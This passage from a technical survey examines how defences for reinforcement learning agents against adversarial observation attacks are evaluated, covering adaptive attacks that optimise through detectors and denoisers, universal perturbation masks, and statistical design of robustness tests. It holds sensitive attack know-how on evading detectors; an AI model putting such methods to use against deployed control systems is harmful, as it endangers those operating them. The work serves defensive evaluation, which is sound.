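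Under Xiong and colleagues' adaptive attack, the agent's return was about 3,620, which is 63% higher than the 2,219 it achieved under the ordinary attack and slightly more than the 3,506 it achieved with no attack. Xiong and colleagues explain that the adaptive attacker has to deal with the defence's randomness and fool the policy and the detector at the same time. That may be why the attack was weak, but it does not make the defence strong. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore that knowledge and use the ordinary attack, so the higher return shows that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised.

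The next table gives each agent's lowest return under the four attacks. The returns in the last column come from applying the published percentage changes, so they are approximate.

| Agent | No attack, with defence | Ordinary attacks, no defence | Ordinary attacks, with defence | Adaptive attacks, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 267 | 2,219 | 3,290 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 | 2,200 |
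| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 187 | 4,005 | 4,760 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 | 1,170 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 7,690 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 | 4,410 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | −893 | 2,137 | 1,770 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 | 1,460 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 420 | 4,042 | 4,820 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 | 1,800 |

For six of the ten agents, the best ordinary attack did more damage than any adaptive attack. The lower value in the last two columns is the fairer estimate of each agent's robustness, and the true worst case may be lower still. By this estimate, agents with the defence still do much better against these attacks than agents without it, but the PPO agent on Ant keeps less than a fifth of its clean return.

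The attack's design may explain part of the problem. According to the main text, the attacker tries to avoid triggering the detector while making the policy choose a bad action from the denoised observation. These aims conflict because the agent uses the denoised observation only after an alarm. If the attacker avoids an alarm, the agent acts on the raw observation, but the attack was optimised for the denoised one. This is the kind of inconsistent loss that Tramèr and colleagues warn about.

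The formulas in the appendix differ from the main text. They reward the attacker for increasing the distance between the detector's output and the clean observation o_t. Since the perturbation itself is at most ε,

$$\|x_t-\det(x_t)\|_\infty\ge\|o_t-\det(x_t)\|_\infty-\varepsilon$$

so a large enough distance must set off the alarm. The agent would then act on the denoised observation, which the rest of the formula does target. If the experiments followed these formulas, the attack was more coherent than the main text suggests, but it spent part of its effort on causing alarms instead of harm. The formulas also contain no averaging over the autoencoders' random numbers.

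A better test would run two attacks and keep the more damaging one. The first would let the detector raise the alarm and maximise the loss of π(den(x)). The second would maximise the loss of π(x) while keeping the detector's score below C. The optimal attack avoids the conflict in principle, because its attacker learns from returns with the whole defence running. Yet it also left five agents with higher returns than its ordinary version did, so its training probably did not find the strongest attack either.

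None of these attacks used a universal mask. A constant shift in a robot's sensor readings can look like another valid state, so the detector might reconstruct it accurately and not flag it. That would depend on the robot and the detector's threshold.

### Who moves last

A mask computed before the developer installed a defence shows whether the defence blocks old attacks. To learn whether the defence has removed the weakness or only moved it, the tester needs to recompute the mask after the defence is installed. The two results can differ widely, as they did for many of the image defences.

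Tekgul and Marchal tested three defences, Visual Foresight, SA-DQN and AD3, under different conditions. They added Visual Foresight to their own DQN agent, and their paper doesn't describe recomputing the masks through the prediction network. In their conference slides, they say the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the victim's network, but they don't mention the defence. They note that UAP-S and UAP-O are the same on the one-frame SA-DQN agent, which suggests that they computed new masks on its network. They didn't use AD3 to compute the masks it had to detect.

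| Defence | Mask probably computed on | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Foresight | The undefended DQN agent | Resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence |
| SA-DQN | The defended agent | Resistance to an attacker with the defended agent's weights |
| AD3 | The agent without its detector | Detection of an attacker who does not try to hide from it |

Visual Foresight's scores of −21 in Pong remain valid because an attacker who knew about the defence could reuse the same masks. Its better scores in Freeway and its perfect results against FGSM are only upper limits on its robustness. SA-DQN's perfect score at ε = 0.01 is stronger evidence of robustness because the attacker used the network that was playing, though another attack might succeed.

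The case for AD3 is weaker because Tekgul and Marchal tested it only against attacks that were not designed to evade it. They discussed two ways around it but tried neither, even though they criticise image detectors because attackers can adapt to them, citing Tramèr and colleagues. Their definition of a successful attack also includes evading known detectors, but their algorithm's only step towards this is to keep the mask small.

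In practice, the attacker can often plan the attack after the defence is in place. Computing a universal mask for the undefended Pong DQN agent took about 5 to 138 seconds on average, depending on the method. A defence would make this slower, but the attacker can prepare in advance. Results for masks computed against the undefended agent are still relevant if an attacker copied the policy before the developer added the defence and never learned of the change.

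A developer might switch between several defences so that the attacker has to compute the mask without knowing which one will be running. An attacker who knows which defences are in the set can still average over them when computing the mask, as with any other random defence.

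## Designing an evaluation of a defence

Suppose a developer adds a defence to a DQN agent that plays Pong. A detector checks each frame, and a denoiser cleans the flagged frames before the agent uses them. The developer trained the denoiser on perturbations of up to 2/255, or two grey levels per pixel. A complete evaluation of this defence would measure how well the agent plays without an attack, at the training budget, and at smaller and larger budgets.

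### Agents and budgets

The developer first trains five agents with the same network and the same stack of four frames but different random starting weights, then tests each one with and without the defence. If the defence were a training method, the developer would need five robustly trained agents and five ordinary ones, again with the same network and stack. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues did not use this control when they compared SA-DQN with Visual Foresight.

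The tests use budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, from half the training budget to four times it. Plotting return against budget shows where the defence stops working. Each budget is a whole number of grey levels, so changes of that size are not lost to rounding when the observation is converted to an 8-bit image. Any perturbation allowed at one budget is also allowed at every larger one, so the true worst return cannot rise as the budget ε increases.

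### Attacks and attacker knowledge

The table pairs five kinds of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge.

| Attack | No weights | Weights | Weights and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | One random pattern per game, moving every pixel up or down by ε | Same test | Same test |
| Per-state | PGD on a surrogate | PGD on the victim's Q-network | PGD through the detector, denoiser and Q-network |
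| Learned attacker | Trained against a surrogate | Trained against the victim with the defence off | Trained against the victim with the defence on |
| Universal, filtered data | Mask from the surrogate's critical states | Mask from the victim's critical states | Mask from critical states, optimised through the defence |
| Universal, unfiltered data | Mask from random states of the surrogate | Mask from random states of the victim | Mask from random states, optimised through the defence |

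The undefended agents face the attacks in the first two columns. Every attacker changes each frame once, as it arrives, and cannot rewrite stored frames. Without this rule, the per-state attack could do more damage because it had more access. The two kinds of universal mask use equal numbers of states, so that any difference in their effects reflects which states the attacker chose.

A random pattern at least as large as any mask within the budget serves as a control. If it does as much damage as an optimised mask, the agent is sensitive to corrupted images in general. The benchmark *ARB4WM* includes such a control. On its robot-arm tasks, the R2-Dreamer agent scored 0.87 under random noise and between 0.47 and 0.65 under five optimised attacks, where 1 means success at every budget.

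An attacker that must be trained may also fail to learn. Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers against agents that balance a pole. The attacker never ended an episode during training against four of the five agents with the worst-case rule, so it had almost nothing to learn from. They did not count these results as evidence of robustness, and trained new attackers with a reward for tilting the pole. A Pong attacker could have the same problem if the defended agent won every rally. The developer could reward the attacker for increasing the distance between paddle and ball, and should first confirm that the same training method defeats an undefended agent.

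### Separate games for computing, choosing and testing

The developer runs the evaluation in four steps, with new games for each:

1. Set the detector's alarm threshold on clean games, then leave the defence unchanged.
2. Record clean games to compute the initial masks. Play further games to train the learned attackers and to update the masks that take the defence into account.
3. Try several versions of each attack, with different random starts and settings, and keep the most damaging one for each victim and budget.
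4. Play new games with the chosen attacks and report only those results.

The last two steps need separate games because the lowest of several noisy results is usually too low. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) ran PGD from five random starting points, with 30 episodes for each, against agents that find their way across a grid. The lowest of the five success rates was 3 to 8 percentage points below the rate from a single start. Chance alone could explain a drop of that size, because if the true success rate were 90% for every start, the lowest of five independent 30-episode results would average six to seven points too low.

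Choosing the defended agent by its test results makes the defence look stronger than it is. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained robot controllers with many settings. They discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full evaluation on the rest, and reported the agent that did best under attack for each method. Part of such an agent's score is due to luck, so evaluators should test it against new attackers and in new episodes before reporting a result. The Pong developer avoids the problem by reporting all five agents.

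### What to report

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Return without attack | Play clean games with the defence running |
| Worst return | For each victim, take the lowest average return over all attacks and the no-attack case |
| Share of actions changed | At each step of an attacked game, compare the agent's action with the one it would have chosen if every frame so far had been clean |
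| False alarms | Count the clean games with at least one alarm, and the alarms per thousand clean frames |
| Time per decision | Time the detector, denoiser and policy together, and give the average and the slowest 1% |
| Outcome after an alarm | Record the score at the first alarm, the final score and the share of games finished |

The worst return has to include the no-attack case because a defence can do more harm than an attacker. On the small grid that Venkatesh and colleagues used, the cautious agent's average worst return was −320 over nine learned attackers. When they counted the no-attack case as a tenth condition, the average fell to −703.

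The average return over attacks is a poor substitute for the worst return, because adding weak attacks raises the average. *ARB4WM* gives R2-Dreamer an overall score of 0.61 on the robot-arm tasks, which includes a score of 0.87 under random noise. Excluding random noise, the average would be 0.56, and the score under the strongest attack was only 0.47.

*ARB4WM* also has a useful measure of how much of the damage a defence repairs:

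$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{undefended}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{undefended}}}$$

Here R_clean is the return without an attack, and the other two are returns under attack with and without the defence. In the Pong results of Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues at ε = 0.01, Visual Foresight recovered 52% of the loss from UAP-S and none of the loss from OSFW(U). In *ARB4WM*, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most when the attacker ignored the defence, but they lost more of that recovery than added Gaussian noise did when the attacker took the defence into account. Gaussian noise lost less only because it had recovered little.

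The share of actions that an attack changes shows whether the agent responds to its input at all. *RoAd-RL*, the software library by Mohan and colleagues, divides the area under the curve of return against ε by its value without an attack. One PPO agent on a simulated motorway scored exactly 1.000 for every combination of attack and defence, but it may have done much the same thing whatever it observed. On a moon-landing task, another PPO agent scored 1.28 under FGSM, meaning that its return was higher on average under attack. Mohan and colleagues explain that this agent was barely better than random before the attack. These relative scores are therefore useful only for agents that play well.

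The detector in *RoAd-RL* shows why the outcome after an alarm matters. For the DQN agent on the moon-landing task, replacing suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered the score under FGSM from 0.79 to −2.02, so the response to alarms did far more harm than the attack.

The developer's detector calls the denoiser and lets the game continue, so the final score already includes the effect of alarms. If the detector suspended play instead, the developer should also let the test games continue past each alarm to the end, to measure how many points suspending play would have saved. The share of clean games that finish without being suspended would show how often false alarms interrupt play.

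An evaluation should report decision times in milliseconds. On the pole-balancing task, the worst-case rule made decisions 34 times slower, but each still took only 1.14 milliseconds, well within the time between two Pong frames. The evaluation should report the slowest decision times as well as the average, because a late action can miss the ball.

### How many games and how many agents

If an agent's true losing rate is p and its games are independent, it wins n games in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest losing rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability equals 5%:

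$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 10, this gives p = 0.26. When Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues report a losing rate of zero over ten games, the agent could still lose about one game in four. To bring the limit below 5%, the developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

or 59 games without a loss. If the agent loses any of them, the developer needs more:

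| Losses observed | Games needed to show a losing rate below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The developer has to choose the number of games in advance, since adding games until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. The same numbers apply to false alarms, so 59 clean games without an alarm show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of clean games would have one. If the agent loses none of 59 games under each attack tested, the developer can claim that its losing rate is below 5% under all of them. This claim needs no adjustment for the number of attacks, because if the true rate under any one attack is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no losses in the games with that attack is at most 5%.

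The games also have to differ from each other. The Atari emulator adds no randomness, so the tester has to vary the starts or sometimes repeat the previous action. Otherwise, 59 games could be nearly identical.

Running more episodes measures each agent's return more precisely, but it doesn't show how much agents from different training runs vary. Venkatesh and colleagues trained five ordinary agents on the pole-balancing task, and all five had a perfect return of 500 without an attack. Under the same random-search attack, their average returns over 50 episodes were 62, 259, 287, 393 and 500, so a developer who had trained only the last agent would have concluded that no defence was needed.

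If returns vary between agents with standard deviation σ_A and between games of the same agent with standard deviation σ_G, the standard error for K agents with n games each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{Kn}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In the pole-balancing example, the five averages have a standard deviation of about 164, so their mean of 300 has a standard error of about 73. Playing thousands of games with the same five agents would hardly reduce that error.

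Worst-case results can vary more across training runs than averages do. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, three training runs of the proposed method had average success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% in the worst attacked condition.

The formula for lost games also applies to failed training runs. If all five of the developer's agents withstand every attack, the method could still produce a fragile agent in up to 45% of training runs. Ten agents would lower this limit to 26%, and it would take 59 to bring it below 5%. Few developers can train that many, so they should report each agent's results separately instead of pooling the games as if they came from one agent.

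The final test runs the defended Pong agents against 13 attacks and the undefended agents against nine, each at four budgets, and runs both groups without an attack. Five agents play 59 games each in every condition, for a total of 26,550 games. This is less than a quarter of the 115,200 episodes that Mohan and colleagues ran, although games of Pong are long. Computing the attacks may take more processing time than playing the games. If the developer can't run the whole test, it would be better to test fewer budgets than to leave out the attacks that take the defence into account.

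### Benchmarks and toolkits in 2025 and 2026

None of the three main benchmarks and toolkits from these two years includes universal perturbations. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest range of disturbances, with more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. It provides random noise and an interface for adversarial attacks, including one in which a language model receives the current state and reward and makes up a false state. A tester could create a constant shift by giving the noise a fixed mean and no spread, but that shift would not target the agent's weaknesses.

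*RoAd-RL* and *ARB4WM* focus on attacks that use the victim's gradients. *RoAd-RL* applies seven defences to the input and tests them with FGSM, PGD and JSMA, an attack that changes only the most influential inputs. Its standard interface gives the attack access to the policy but not to the defence. It runs each configuration with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed and budget, but the seeds vary the episodes of a single trained agent. *ARB4WM* tests four agents that learn a model of their world, on 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and includes attacks that take the defence into account. In its tests of timing, attacking the first half of an episode usually did more damage than attacking the second half, and attacking every fourth frame did little damage.

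Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for every method and task and tested each attacker over 1,000 episodes, which took about 1,382 processor-hours per method and task. PA-AD used two thirds of that time but was the most damaging of their three types of attack in only 3 of 24 cases. Robust SARSA used the least processor time and was the most damaging in 13. It learns a Q-function for the victim and looks for observations that lead to low-value actions. A varied set of attacks can therefore be more useful than a large number of attackers of one type that takes a lot of computation.

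Even this evaluation reports only one agent per method and task. On Walker2d, the agent trained with the SA penalty had a return of 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the strongest attack. At the same budget, the median of 21 SA-PPO agents in the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues had a return of 2,908 under attack. The stronger attacks, different training settings or chance could explain the difference, but we cannot tell which from a single agent.

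Andam and colleagues average only the middle half of the returns, which hides rare failures. If a Pong agent won 80% of its games 21–0 and lost the rest 0–21, its ordinary average would be 12.6, but the average of the middle half would be a perfect 21.

| Work | Type | Observation attacks | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Toolkit | Random noise, adversarial attacks | No |
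| Mohan and colleagues | Toolkit | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | No |
| *ARB4WM* | Benchmark | Random noise, five gradient attacks | No |
| Andam and colleagues | Single study | Three types of learned attack | No |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Single study | Learned attackers, PGD, random search | Constant sensor errors only |
| Wang and colleagues | Single study | Six attacks on DreamerV3 | Yes |
| Kalra and colleagues | Single study | Masks for robot arms trained by imitation | Yes |
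| *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* | Single study | Three attacks with different access to the policy | Yes |

Wang and colleagues' comparison is the closest to what a toolkit for reinforcement learning agents would need. They let each attack prepare on clean episodes, then freeze whatever it has computed before the test begins, but they do not test any defences.

Leaving out universal masks could change which defence looks best. On the moon-landing task, Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence, raising one agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. But averaging cannot remove a constant mask. Adding universal masks to *RoAd-RL* would take little work, since a new attack only has to return the observation plus a stored mask. The tester would still have to compute the mask for each victim, and again with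 the defence running.
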